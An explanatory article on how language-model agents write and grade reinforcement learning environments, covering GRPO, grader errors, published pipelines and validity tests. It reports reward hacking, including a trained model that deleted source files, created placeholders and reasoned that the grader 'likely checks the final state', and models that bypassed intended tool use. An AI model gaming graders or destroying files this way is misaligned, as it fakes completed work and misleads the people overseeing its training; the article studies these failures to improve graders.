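# AI agents as builders and graders of reinforcement learning environments

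## What a training environment contains and why agents now write them

A reinforcement learning environment for an AI agent consists of a simulated place to work, a job to do there and a way to score the result. Developers use these environments to train language models that use tools over many steps, such as typing commands, querying a database or clicking through a copy of a website. The model attempts the job several times, each attempt earns a score, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the job, so the score alone has to define what counts as doing it.

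People built the early environments by hand, and some companies still do. In research published during 2026, though, language models have written thousands of environments, including the scripts that score attempts. Language models also score attempts directly when no script can separate good results from bad ones. Both practices rely on the models' mistakes in writing environments and scoring attempts being rare or harmless enough for the trained model to improve anyway.

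### The parts of an environment

In an invented example, a folder holds 40 invoice files and a company's payment policy, which defines when an invoice is overdue. The instruction is to create a file called overdue.csv that lists the overdue invoices and their total. A builder agent, which is a language-model agent that writes environments, produced the folder, the instruction and a short script that runs after the attempt ends. The script checks that overdue.csv exists, has the right columns and contains a total of 12480. The attempt earns 1 if all three checks pass and 0 otherwise.

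The instruction is the *task*. The folder is the *workspace*, the simulated place whose state changes as the agent acts. In other environments, the workspace is a database or a replica of a web shop. The agent also needs *tools*, here a command line. The script is the *grader*, which many papers call the verifier. It turns an attempt into a number called the *reward*. The overview *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* adds a fifth part, the *scaffold*, which is the program that passes the model's commands to the workspace and feeds the output back.

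Definitions of "environment" vary. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment vendors and AI laboratories for the research organisation Epoch AI, use the word for the workspace and tools alone, and count the task and grader separately. This distinction is practical because one clone of a spreadsheet program can serve hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment commonly comes with a single task.

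*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the environment more formally, as a partially observable Markov decision process. It has a state, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, observations that only ever reveal part of the state, and a reward function. In the invoice case, the state is everything in the folder, and an observation is whatever one command prints on the screen. The agent has to choose its next command based on the commands and output so far.

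Hand-made environments often also include a *reference solution*, a stored solution that the trained model does not see. Whoever writes the grader can test it on this solution. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task in Terminal-Bench, the standard benchmark for command-line agents, has an instruction, a container (a sealed copy of a small computer system), a test suite and a reference solution, called an "oracle solution", that demonstrates one valid approach.

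### From rewards to weights

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, which is unrelated to the payment policy in the folder. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. A single rollout with a reward of 1 provides little information by itself, since the policy may always solve that task. Comparing rollouts of the same task is more useful.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method that much of this field uses in some form, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy makes a group of G rollouts of one task. The grader scores them r₁ to r_G, and each rollout then gets an *advantage*:

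Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight rollouts of the invoice task earn the reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If seven of the eight succeeded, each success would get only +0.38 and the one failure would get −2.65, because the rarer outcome is further from the mean.

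The update raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A clipping rule limits how much one update gains from moving the policy further. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the command that opened the payment policy gets the same credit as a pointless directory listing two steps later. Over many rollouts, the credit for useless steps averages out because those steps also appear in failures.

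An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network instead of from the group. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO with the same kind of reward, which is 1 if the final tests pass and 0 otherwise.

If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the group contributes no gradient in GRPO, whether the policy solved the task every time or never. Each reward equals the group mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula Li and colleagues give includes a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero, and every advantage is zero. *DAPO* (2025), a refinement of GRPO, therefore discards such groups and samples more tasks until the batch is full of groups with mixed results.

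A large share of rollouts can be wasted. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on command-line tasks with groups of 32 rollouts, and in roughly 40% of groups all 32 failed. Presumably some of those tasks were too hard for the policy and others were impossible for anyone, but the rewards are the same in both cases.

### Kinds of grader and kinds of error

The invoice script belongs to the most common family, *tests*, which run code in the workspace after the rollout to check files, processes or program output. Gandhi and colleagues have a model write such tests for every task and keep them hidden from the policy. Tests don't always require an exact match. Some of the graders that Ivison and colleagues generate set a threshold, such as accuracy of at least 0.95, and others feed a program random inputs and compare its output with that of a trusted version.

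When the workspace is a database, a grader can compare its final state with the expected one. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* gives the example of a customer who wants to return an item. The agent looks up the order, applies the shop's return rules and issues a refund. The grader then checks whether the final database matches the expected one, regardless of the steps the agent took.

An *answer checker* looks only at the final answer and compares it with a stored one. The rule in *DAPO* gives +1 if the two are equivalent and −1 if they are not. Mathematical answers come in many notations, and a parser can misread them, so *DAPO* uses a language model to rewrite problems so that their answers are integers. If the original answer has the form (a+√b)/c, the rewritten problem asks for a+b+c.

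Some tasks, such as writing a letter to a customer whose invoice is overdue, have no end state that code can check. For these, the grader is often a *judge*, a language model that reads the result and scores it, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. A judge may also have a reference answer for comparison. A judge with neither a reference solution nor a reference answer is a *reference-free grader*, and its score depends entirely on its own understanding of the task.

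Any of these can be wrong. The standard for judging them is the *true reward*, which is what an error-free grader would give based on the task designer's intent. A *false positive* is a reward given to a rollout that did not do the task, and a *false negative* is a reward withheld from a rollout that did.

The invoice grader can make both kinds of error. It never checks the rows of overdue.csv, so it passes a rollout that adds up the right invoices but lists only three of them. It also passes a file with the correct headings, no rows and the figure 12480. Yet a careful rollout may fail for writing the total as "12,480.00", because the script accepts only the bare digits. Worse, the builder agent may have misread its own payment policy, counting thirty days from the invoice date where the text says thirty days from delivery. Then 12480 is the wrong total, and the grader consistently fails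 rollouts that follow the text and passes those that share the builder's misreading.

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes rewards that come from running deterministic code as "hard to game". That is true of good checks, but the invoice script is deterministic and objective, and a policy could still satisfy it without listing any invoices. *Reward hacking* means getting reward by satisfying the grader without doing the task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named robustness against it as the most important quality of an environment. One of them said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked."

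Ivison and colleagues report a case close to the invented one. In a Terminal-Bench task, their trained model had to extract figures from financial documents into an invoice summary. It accidentally deleted the originals, made placeholder files with the same names and wrote the summary by hand. In its reasoning, it wrote that the evaluation "likely checks the final state". The benchmark's grader gave this rollout 0. The invoice script checks only overdue.csv, so it would have given the rollout 1 if the total had been right, even though all 40 invoices were gone.

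### The shortage of tasks

A small benchmark can measure a model well. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, all made and checked by people, and a lighter companion benchmark has 100. Gandhi and colleagues say existing benchmarks have hundreds of tasks at most.

Training uses up tasks much faster. Ivison and colleagues trained for 500 steps, with 8 tasks per step and 32 rollouts of each task, for a total of 4,000 groups and 128,000 rollouts. This excludes groups that the software discarded because all their rollouts received the same reward. A run of that size using only the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks would repeat each one about 45 times, and the benchmark would then be useless for measuring what the model can do on unfamiliar work.

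Tasks also become less useful for training as the policy improves. By the end of training on the easier *Endless Terminals* tasks, Ivison and colleagues' policy solved so many of them every time that each step needed seven times the minimum number of rollouts to fill a batch. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that they want the policy to solve a task at least 2 or 3% of the time at the start, and that they might retire the task at around 70%. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a need for a continual stream of environments that are solvable but still challenging.

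Buying tasks from people is expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task. At those prices, the 13,565 environments that Ivison and colleagues generated would have cost between $2.7 million and $27 million, while renting the sandboxes for one of their training runs would cost about $3,150. Workspaces cost extra. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, estimates that a replica of a website costs about $20,000.

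Large developers pay for environments. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of such sites, and WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation* relays an account in The Atlantic of an invented pillow manufacturer with financial records, internal emails and office gossip. But money does not remove the limit on supervision. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck", and a researcher wondered how to make sure hired task writers are not "just using LLMs".

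Much of the published research no longer uses hired writers. Gandhi and colleagues generated 3,255 tasks without human annotation. *SETA* (2026) has over 4,500, and the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists a project with more than 45,000 containers made from about 10,000 code repositories. *SPADE* (2026) attributes this work to the same bottleneck: people cannot curate enough environments by hand.

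A model can write tasks that are useful for its own training. Ivison and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter model write 3,100 environments and then trained it on them, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 27.3%. They tentatively suggest that building a problem can be easier than solving it, as with a sudoku. The same is true of the invoice task. A builder that first decides which invoices are overdue and then writes 40 files to match already knows the answer, while the policy has to find it by reading the files.

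Past a few thousand tasks, the size of a training set does not determine how well the model performs. Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with the same recipe on a range of published sets and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It scored 22.0% with a set of 602 tasks, 28.4% with the 2,492 *Endless Terminals* tasks, 27.3% with a set of 37,484, and 29.6% with their own 13,565. The standard errors are between 1.4 and 1.8 points, so the order among the higher-scoring sets is uncertain. The sets also differ in difficulty, in subject matter and in how well their graders work.

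Graders are the hardest part of an environment to inspect in bulk, and automation has removed many of the people who would have inspected them. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned 80,870 recordings of real command-line sessions into 1,530 benchmark tasks, and people reviewed 200 of them. In *Agent-World* (2026), a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, found the material for the environments, wrote the tasks, and generated the grading code and rubrics. If that model misread a payment policy, the script that grades every rollout could contain the same mistake.

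## How agents write workspaces, tasks and graders

Most public knowledge about automatic environment building comes from papers in which a team describes its own pipeline, reports how many environments it produced and usually trains a model on them. These papers explain the procedure well, but they are weaker evidence that the environments are correct, because the same team built the environments and chose the checks.

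The pipelines differ mainly in whether they start with the task, the answer, the tools, or a website or program that people have already written. A mistake in the starting point spreads to everything built on it.

### Agent World Model, stage by stage

Agent World Model, from researchers at the University of North Carolina and the data company Snowflake, begins with the task. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to have GPT-5 write 1,000 environments that imitate the software behind shops, banks and booking services.

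The human input is a list of 100 popular website names. The model proposes further scenarios from these, and a classifier removes those, such as news sites, that don't revolve around creating, reading, updating and deleting records. A second filter compares embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) to remove near-duplicates, and caps on each category keep online shops from dominating the collection. The remaining scenarios include real services such as Jira and invented ones such as a practice manager for veterinary clinics.

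GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each scenario, before any workspace exists. Each task must include specific details, such as a product number, and be possible through tool calls alone. GPT-5 also writes the tasks as if the user has already logged in.

These ten tasks are the specification for the software. GPT-5 reads them and designs a database with only the tables they need. It then works out what must be true at the start of each task and writes rows to match. A task about updating stock, for instance, needs at least one product in stock. The average database has 18.5 tables and 129 records.

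Next, the model writes a specification that lists every tool with its parameters and response format, and then writes the Python code that implements the tools. In pilot runs, an environment could need more than 3,000 lines of code, and asking for the code directly often produced inconsistent interfaces. Finished environments average 35 tools and about 2,000 lines.

GPT-5 writes the grader for each task last. It writes a function that compares the database before and after the rollout and extracts the differences relevant to the task, and it writes success and failure criteria in plain language. A judge, also GPT-5, reads all this along with the rollout transcript and picks one of four labels. "Completed" gives a reward of 1, "partially completed" gives 0.1, and "agent error" and "environment error" both give 0. A malformed tool call ends the rollout immediately with a reward of −1.

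### What the repair loop repairs

Generated code often fails to run, so Wang and colleagues added a repair loop to the stages that produce code. If a new component crashes when the software runs it, a separate model call condenses the error message into a short diagnosis. GPT-5 then tries again with the diagnosis added to its prompt, up to five times. The reported success rates are 88.3% for databases, 88.2% for sample data and 86.8% for environment code, with an average of about 1.1 attempts.

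"Success" has a narrow meaning here. A database passes if fewer than 10% of its tables fail to build, and the same threshold applies to the sample rows. The environment code passes if the server starts, answers a health check and lists its tools. If all five attempts miss the threshold, the pipeline uses the best one and continues. The loop doesn't check whether the tools behave correctly, such as whether issuing a refund moves the money. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it fixes runtime errors "without deeper semantic validation".

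The grading code gets the least scrutiny. The paper reports no success rate for it, and it accounts for only $2.21 of the $57.09 total cost of 100 samples, compared with $23.74 for specifying the tools. A grading function that runs without error but checks the wrong column would be accepted.

Wang and colleagues had two models inspect 100 finished environments for bugs the loop had missed. GPT-5.1 reported bugs in 74% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. Many of these bugs are minor. By manual inspection, 44% were failures to handle unusual inputs such as an empty field, and only about 4% of rollouts in training ran into an environment error. Bugs that block a task are more serious, and GPT-5.1 estimated that they affect 14.0% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 11.5%.

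A blocked task can harm training. If every rollout scores 0, the group drops out of the GRPO update and the task wastes only computing time. But this reward scheme also gives 0.1 for partial completion and −1 for malformed calls, so a group of rollouts on an impossible task can still have mixed rewards. The update then favours the attempts that looked closest to finished.

Blocked tasks also make it less clear how hard the environments are. Between 23.7% and 28.2% of the training tasks, depending on the size of the policy, were never solved during training. Wang and colleagues read this as evidence of "genuinely challenging tasks", but by their own estimate of blocked tasks, about half of the unsolved ones could be broken.

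A builder can pass the repair loop almost every time and still leave bugs in most environments. In the paper, replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the builder raised the success rate from 86.8% to 99% for environment code and to 100% for both databases and sample data. The average number of bugs per environment fell from 2.70 to 2.11, but the share of environments with at least one bug rose from 83% to 89%.

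### A judge to make up for faulty workspaces

Wang and colleagues compare database states in code, then let a language model overrule the result. They say this is because the workspaces are imperfect, so a strict state check produces false negatives. In one of their cases, an agent tried to create a routine and the database looked the same before and after. Code alone would have recorded a failure. The transcript showed that the request had succeeded and that nothing in the database needed to change, so the language model marked the task completed.

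The code helps catch the opposite error, in which a judge accepts a failed run. In another case, a faulty tool call led an agent to create a duplicate of an event and then add a session to the duplicate. Each later call returned success, so a judge with only the transcript could easily have accepted the result. The state comparison showed that the original event had not changed.

Wang and colleagues trained policies with each kind of grader and tested them on BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool calling. Their 8-billion-parameter policy scored 53.8 before training, 55.5 after training with a judge given only the transcript, 60.0 with code alone and 65.9 with the two combined. Training their 4-billion-parameter policy with the transcript-only judge lowered its score from 54.9 to 51.9. The combination looks clearly better, but the comparison with code alone isn't controlled, because the code-only grader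 gave no partial credit.

Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge agrees with itself, which doesn't show whether its verdicts are correct. They had three models judge each of 100 rollouts five times. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times on 90.8% of the rollouts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.0% and the open model Qwen3.5 on 76.3%. They conclude that the judge is highly reliable for training, but a judge that misreads a refund rule the same way five times gets a perfect score on this test. GPT-5, the judge in their training runs, wasn't one of the three models tested.

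### Fixing the answer first

Agent World Model builds the workspace before anyone has worked out the right answer. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, think the order should be reversed. Their pipeline, built at Amazon, first writes a blueprint that sets out how to solve the task, what the workspace must contain and what the grader will check, and then builds the workspace. The user's question reveals as little of the blueprint as the chosen difficulty allows.

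In the running example, a purchasing manager asks whether his Asia-Pacific vendors are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". Under the blueprint, the agent has to answer by filtering a delivery log to metals suppliers in that region for the third quarter of 2026, calculating the share of deliveries that came on time, finding the required share in a table of policies and comparing the two. The blueprint also includes traps. One policy sets a threshold of 85% for a different measure, eight deliveries belong to a region that changed mid-quarter, and the log shows only 50 rows at a time.

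The builder agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then fills the two tables with a total of 1,000 rows. The pipeline runs the blueprint's calculation on the finished tables rather than using any figure the model proposed. The result is 78 of 96 deliveries on time, or 81.25%, against a requirement of 90%. The grader accepts a rate within one percentage point of 81.25% and also checks the threshold and the conclusion.

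Computing the answer from the workspace removes one common source of error. A builder agent that writes 40 invoices may well get their total wrong if it guesses, but not if it runs a sum over the files. Computing the answer doesn't help if the agent has misread the payment policy on which the calculation is based.

A separate pass is supposed to catch such problems by checking that no other outcome is equally defensible. The purchasing example shows that this is hard. Twelve deliveries in the log are labelled "Precision Metals", a retired name for the category, and the grader penalises any agent that includes them. But if the company only renamed the category, those are metals deliveries, and a careful analyst might well count them.

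The paper's other full example, on the share of special-education evaluations that schools complete on time, contains a plainer mistake. One row lists a school with 24 evaluations due and 20 completed on time, which is 83.3%, but the percentage stored in that row is 84.6%. The target is 85%, and the grader accepts a shortfall within half a percentage point of 0.4. An agent that recalculates the rate from the counts gets a shortfall of 1.7 points and fails on that school. The stored answer does follow from the workspace, as the method is meant to ensure, but from a percentage that contradicts the counts.

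Noronha and colleagues show that repair matters. In the harder of their two settings, they generated 350 tasks and kept 280 after three rounds of repair. The share of tasks that were hard for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that its average score was below 0.30, fell from 57% before repair to 39% afterwards. The number of hard tasks fell by about 90, from about 200 to about 110. Only 70 tasks were discarded, so some must have stopped being hard once their defects were fixed. Anyone who selects training tasks by low success rate alone will collect many broken ones.

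People also inspected every task that Noronha and colleagues kept for this test. The team estimates that generating a task costs $2 to $8, excluding inspection, compared with $500 to $1,000 for one written by an expert.

The blueprint still uses judges for open-ended answers, while code grades numbers and lists. One judge assesses the method, another assesses the outcome, and a third model combines their assessments into one reward. The third model's instructions suggest 0.3 to 0.5 for good reasoning with a wrong answer, and 0.5 to 0.7 for weak reasoning with a right answer. A policy can therefore earn up to half the reward for a wrong answer if the first judge accepts its reasoning as good.

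### Starting from a website or a solved problem

Another way to limit invention is to copy something that exists. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) give a coding agent screenshots of a real website and have it rebuild the site with its own code and database. The agent then tests the copy in a browser and fixes what doesn't work. Each site takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average, including debugging and writing tasks. SemiAnalysis estimated that a commercial replica costs about $20,000, though nobody has shown that the two are of similar quality.

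Along with the site, the coding agent writes a software library that can query the database directly. The policy can't use this library. A language model writes each task together with a short validation program that uses the library. If the program runs and returns something, the task counts as executable, and the result becomes the expected answer. In one task, the policy must find the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program searches for listings in Columbus, sorts them by price and takes the first. The grader then checks whether the policy's answer contains that apartment's name.

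Chae and colleagues had four graduate students check a sample of about 30 cases. The students found that 90% of the tasks were executable but only 76% of the graders were correct. With so few cases, the 76% could be off by about 15 points in either direction. The most common fault was that resetting a site to its starting point sometimes filled the database with new random data, so that, for example, the stored answer named an apartment that was no longer the cheapest. Chae and colleagues say that running the validation program again fixes this.

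They also argue that the 76% remains informative because the graders are "fully verifiable and rule-based". A rule does give the same result every time, and someone can read it to see why. For training, though, a rule that is always wrong may be worse than a judge that is sometimes wrong, because the policy gets the same false signal on every attempt.

Building the sites is unreliable. Chae and colleagues report 149 sites and 7,400 tasks, but 39 of the 136 sites in their failure analysis failed, mainly because of missing startup scripts and failed task generation. Some failures occurred because more than a hundred web applications ran on one server and competed for the same network ports, so those failures are weak evidence of the coding agent's ability.

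*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) starts from programming exercises that already have solutions. A language model splits each solution into small functions and turns these into tools. In one exercise, the policy has to find the number closest to K in a sorted list. It is told that the list has five entries and that K is 8, but it can't see the list. It has to look up entries one at a time, find 2, 5 and 9, and submit 9. The grader checks the submitted answer.

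This pipeline checks solvability much more strictly than by confirming that a server starts. A model writes test inputs, and the original solution supplies the correct outputs. The model then writes ten programs that try to solve the exercise using only the tools. If at least one passes all the tests within the time and memory limits, the pipeline keeps the environment and uses the successful program as its reference solution. After further filtering, Du and colleagues have about 13,000 environments and more than 80,000 starting configurations.

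The check can miss errors in the original solution, because both the tools and the stored answers come from it. If that solution mishandles an unusual input, the tools may mishandle it in the same way, and a program that relies on them will reproduce the wrong answer and pass. The model that writes the ten programs also has an advantage over the policy, because it sees example outputs for each tool, which Du and colleagues withhold during training.

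Du and colleagues keep only configurations that take between 10 and 256 tool calls and that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves in at most one of four attempts. This removes easy tasks, but it would also raise the share of any tasks with wrong stored answers, since a capable model normally fails those.

Once they had enough information, models that reason at length sometimes worked out the answer without using the tools and submitted it. The grader rewarded these answers because they were correct, but the environment was meant to teach tool use. Du and colleagues made the inputs harder, which made this shortcut less practical, and did not change the grader.

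### Testing the tools before writing the tasks

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang et al., 2026) first builds a "skeleton", which consists of the rules, the kinds of data and the tools, and tests it before there are any tasks. It then adds scenarios, each with its own starting data, task and grader. It produces about 7,000 scenarios from 191 skeletons.

The themes come from existing collections of tasks. A language model reads a task and infers what kind of software the task would take place in. Other model calls plan the data and tools and write the code, one tool at a time.

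Two agents then test the result. The first, which can't see the code, looks at the current data and makes a tool call. The call may be deliberately wrong, such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist. The second agent reads the tool's source code, the response and the change in the data, and decides whether the tool behaved as it should. After 100 rounds, Song and colleagues discard any skeleton on which fewer than 85% of the calls pass. Testing accounts for about three quarters of the roughly $1 cost of a skeleton. It checks how the tools behave, which goes well beyond what the repair loop in Agent World Model does.

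An 85% cut-off is still lenient for long tasks. If each call had an independent 15% chance of failing, only about one in five ten-call tasks would finish without a fault. This estimate overstates the problem for some tasks, because real faults cluster in particular tools and many of the test calls are deliberately unusual. But a skeleton can pass with one completely broken tool, which makes every task that depends on that tool impossible.

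A model writes the graders after the testing, so the two agents never see them. It breaks each task into a checklist and writes one function per item, which checks the final data and returns true or false. The reward is the share of functions that return true. Song and colleagues chose this design partly because short functions are easier for a model to write. A drawback is that some conditions may hold from the start. If one item requires that the customer's other orders stay unchanged, a rollout that does nothing satisfies it and receives part of the reward. A rejection test, which gives the grader an empty or wrong submission to see whether it withholds the reward, would reveal such items.

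### Using two agents to test the reward

All these checks test parts of an environment. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether the reward as a whole depends on skill. Its environments are small games about navigation, manipulation and finding patterns. A model expands a theme into a description and then into a structured specification. Coding agents turn the specification into a program, using a repair loop like the one in Agent World Model. In 8 of the 36 games in the final set, the wording is deliberately misleading. For example, poison restores health and water reduces it.

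The average environment cost $4.12, and 90% ran successfully. Zhang and colleagues then tested their environments in three stages. A simple agent plays briefly to expose crashes. A validator checks that the environment can produce levels with a reachable goal. Two agents then play the same game, one based on GPT-4o-mini and the other on the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. If the weaker agent consistently earns more reward, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward is close to random and discard the game. Of 100 themes, 65 passed all three stages.

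Checking that a stronger model outscores a weaker one is an attractive way to test a grader because nobody needs to know the right answer. The test catches a reward with its sign reversed, and some rewards that are mostly noise, but it can't distinguish skill at the task from skill at satisfying the grader. For example, the invoice script from the first section passes any file with the right headings and the right total. The stronger model is more likely to add up the invoices correctly, and also more likely to find that the script doesn't check the rows. It scores higher either way, so the script passes the test.

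Two of the other teams make the same inference less formally. Song and colleagues find that stronger models win more often on a sample of 50 scenarios, and take this to confirm that their graders are valid. Noronha and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.6 does much better on their tasks than the open model gpt-oss-120b. Both results are evidence that the graders don't assign rewards at random, but they give little reason to think that any particular grader is right, because a set in which a quarter of the graders were wrong could easily rank the models in the same order.

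### How much a yield depends on the check

A yield is the share of environments that passed a paper's chosen checks. In *AutoEnv*, 90% of environments run and 65% pass all three stages. Yields are hard to compare between papers because a "success" can be a server that starts, a program that solves the exercise or a task that passed human inspection.

The few cases where one team examined another's method suggest that the choice of check matters a lot. Song and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate their environments for the match between tools and code, correct behaviour and robustness, and the averages were above 8.5 on all three. They report that its ratings agreed closely with human ratings. Wang and colleagues asked the same model which tasks in a sample of the same collection would be blocked by a bug, and it flagged 46.8% of them. GPT-5.1 flagged 57.1%. The high ratings are compatible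 with the high share of blocked tasks, because well-written tools may still not allow a task that someone sets later. Wang and colleagues were also comparing a rival's environments with their own, and no person checked the verdicts task by task in the comparison they report.

Noronha and colleagues used Agent World Model as a baseline, generating 300 tasks for their own set of seven tools. After manually reviewing the graders and the consistency of the workspaces, they discarded 28% of the tasks, leaving 217, though the method's code stage has a reported success rate of 86.8%. They too had a competing product to present, and they used the method in a setting it wasn't designed for.

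Outsiders can try to review Agent World Model because its pipeline and environments are public. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, has described a pipeline that produced thousands of executable environments for its V3.2 model. But it released neither the pipeline nor the environments, as Wang and colleagues note, so outsiders, including rivals, cannot review them.

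## Validity tests and what each one guarantees

A validity test is a check that developers run on an environment before training. In most of these tests, the developer gives the grader a submission that clearly deserves a reward, or clearly doesn't, and checks whether the grader scores it correctly. How much this shows depends on which submissions the developer tries. The invoice script checks that overdue.csv exists, has the right columns and contains the total 12480. Four submissions are enough to find two faults in it.

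| Submission | Reward from the script | True reward | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder agent's own overdue.csv | 1 | 1 | Acceptance of the reference solution |
| The untouched folder | 0 | 0 | Rejection of an empty submission |
| A correct file that writes the total as 12480.00 | 0 | 1 | Acceptance of a different correct solution |
| A file with the right total and the wrong invoices in its rows | 1 | 0 | Rejection of a near miss |

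The script passes the acceptance test and the empty-folder test, the two tests that take the least compute. A script that gave full reward to any folder containing a file called overdue.csv would also pass both. Passing them shows only that a script rewards the reference solution differently from an empty folder.

Two more tests check the rest of the environment. A solvability check tests whether the task can be completed in the workspace as built, and would catch a folder where half the invoices have no dates. A leak test looks for places where the policy could find the total, 12480, without adding up any invoices, such as a copy of the script in the same folder.

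### Sixteen attempts at one task

After a model writes a task, its container and its tests, Gandhi and colleagues check whether the task is solvable by having o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, attempt it 16 times. They keep the task if at least one attempt passes. This is a filter on pass@16, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the grader. About half of the candidates fail the filter, and o3 succeeds in all 16 attempts on roughly half of those that remain.

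A pass shows that some series of commands in this workspace satisfies these tests. It rules out a missing file that would make every attempt fail, and a test that no output could satisfy. It doesn't show that the successful attempt did the task, because nobody has yet verified that the tests check for that correctly.

Sixteen failures are weaker evidence than they look. If o3 solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all 16 with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

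(1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

Sixteen failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 17%. A task that o3 solves one time in ten has an 18.5% chance of failing the filter. Lowering the bound to 2% would take 149 failures in a row. Gandhi and colleagues describe the tasks they discard as underspecified or invalid, and many probably are, but some may be sound tasks that o3 finds hard, and others may be solvable tasks whose tests reject correct work.

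The filter also lets through tasks that it should stop. Suppose that a task is impossible, but its grader wrongly passes 5% of attempts. The chance of at least one pass in 16 attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

About 56% of such tasks would survive. With a false-pass rate of 1%, about 15% would.

Impossible tasks that pass the filter are worse for training than impossible tasks with sound graders, which only waste rollouts when the reward is 0 or 1. An impossible task passes only if o3 satisfied its grader at least once without doing the task, so any reward the policy receives on it is a false positive. If the policy can trigger that error often enough for training to reinforce it, it is an *exploitable false positive*.

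Requiring two passes instead of one would cut the share of these tasks that survive from 56% to 19%. But among sound tasks that o3 solves one time in ten, it would raise the share discarded from 18.5% to just over half. A stricter threshold reduces one problem but worsens the other, while more attempts or a better grader would help with both.

The 56% figure assumes that every impossible task has the same 5% false-pass rate, but real graders vary. If one grader in twenty passed everything and the rest never made this mistake, the average would still be 5%, but only 5% of the impossible tasks would survive. The 17% bound doesn't have this weakness, since repeated attempts by one model from the same starting state are close to independent. But it applies to o3's success rate with a simple command-line loop, and another agent might do better.

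The overview *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* lists solvability as one of four common filters. The other three remove tasks that every model solves immediately, tasks that resemble a benchmark, and tasks that produce no useful update for the current policy. These three make a collection more useful but don't test whether its graders are right. Dropping tasks that the solver passes 16 times out of 16, as the overview suggests, can even increase the share of tasks with faulty graders. In the *Endless Terminals* collection, it would remove about half of all tasks but almost none of the impossible tasks whose graders wrongly pass 5% of attempts, so the share of those impossible tasks would roughly double.

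### When one agent writes the question and the answer

An acceptance test needs a correct solution, and the agent that wrote the task can easily supply one. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing command-line tasks, estimates how often the current policy solves each one, and then chooses whether to make it harder, easier or just different. A model then rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and container together. The new environment enters training only if its reference solution earns a reward of 1 under its own tests. Each of the four methods compared in the paper had to build between 194 and 210 task folders to get 100 that passed.

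This test gives firmer evidence of solvability than 16 attempts by an outside model, because the pipeline already has a solution that satisfies the grader. It also catches mismatches between parts, such as a test that looks for a file under a name the instruction never mentions and the solution never uses, so passing it establishes that the parts agree with each other.

When one agent wrote everything, agreement between the reference solution and the grader is weak evidence that they are correct. If the builder misread the payment policy and counted from the invoice date instead of the delivery date, both will contain the same wrong total, 12480. The reference solution will still pass and an empty folder will still fail, as they should. If the builder also wrote the near misses, it may have included a file with the correct total, which the grader will reject as expected. The grader then passes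 every validity test even though it checks for the wrong total.

An outside solver helps less than one might expect. Suppose that a solver reads the payment policy correctly nine times out of ten and otherwise makes the builder's mistake. Its correct answers fail the builder's grader, but a single attempt that repeats the mistake is enough to keep the task. The chance of at least one such attempt in 16 is 81%. A filter that requires only one pass doesn't account for the fact that most of the solver's answers agreed with each other and disagreed with the grader.

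A test is less circular when the reference answer comes from something people wrote. *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) collects scientific code from 7,110 public repositories, most of it accompanying published work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash merges each analysis into a single program, which the pipeline runs and then cuts into tasks, such as repeating the whole analysis or restoring a missing function. The pipeline uses the output of the relevant part as the reference answer and generates an evaluation script to match its format. A model rewrites the code and decides what to ask, but it doesn't invent the science.

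A different model, GPT-5.5, then checks whether each environment runs, grades reliably and makes scientific sense. If it finds a fault, DeepSeek-V4-Flash revises the environment, for up to three rounds. These revisions recover 49.4% of the environments that fail at first. The final collection has 97,659 environments.

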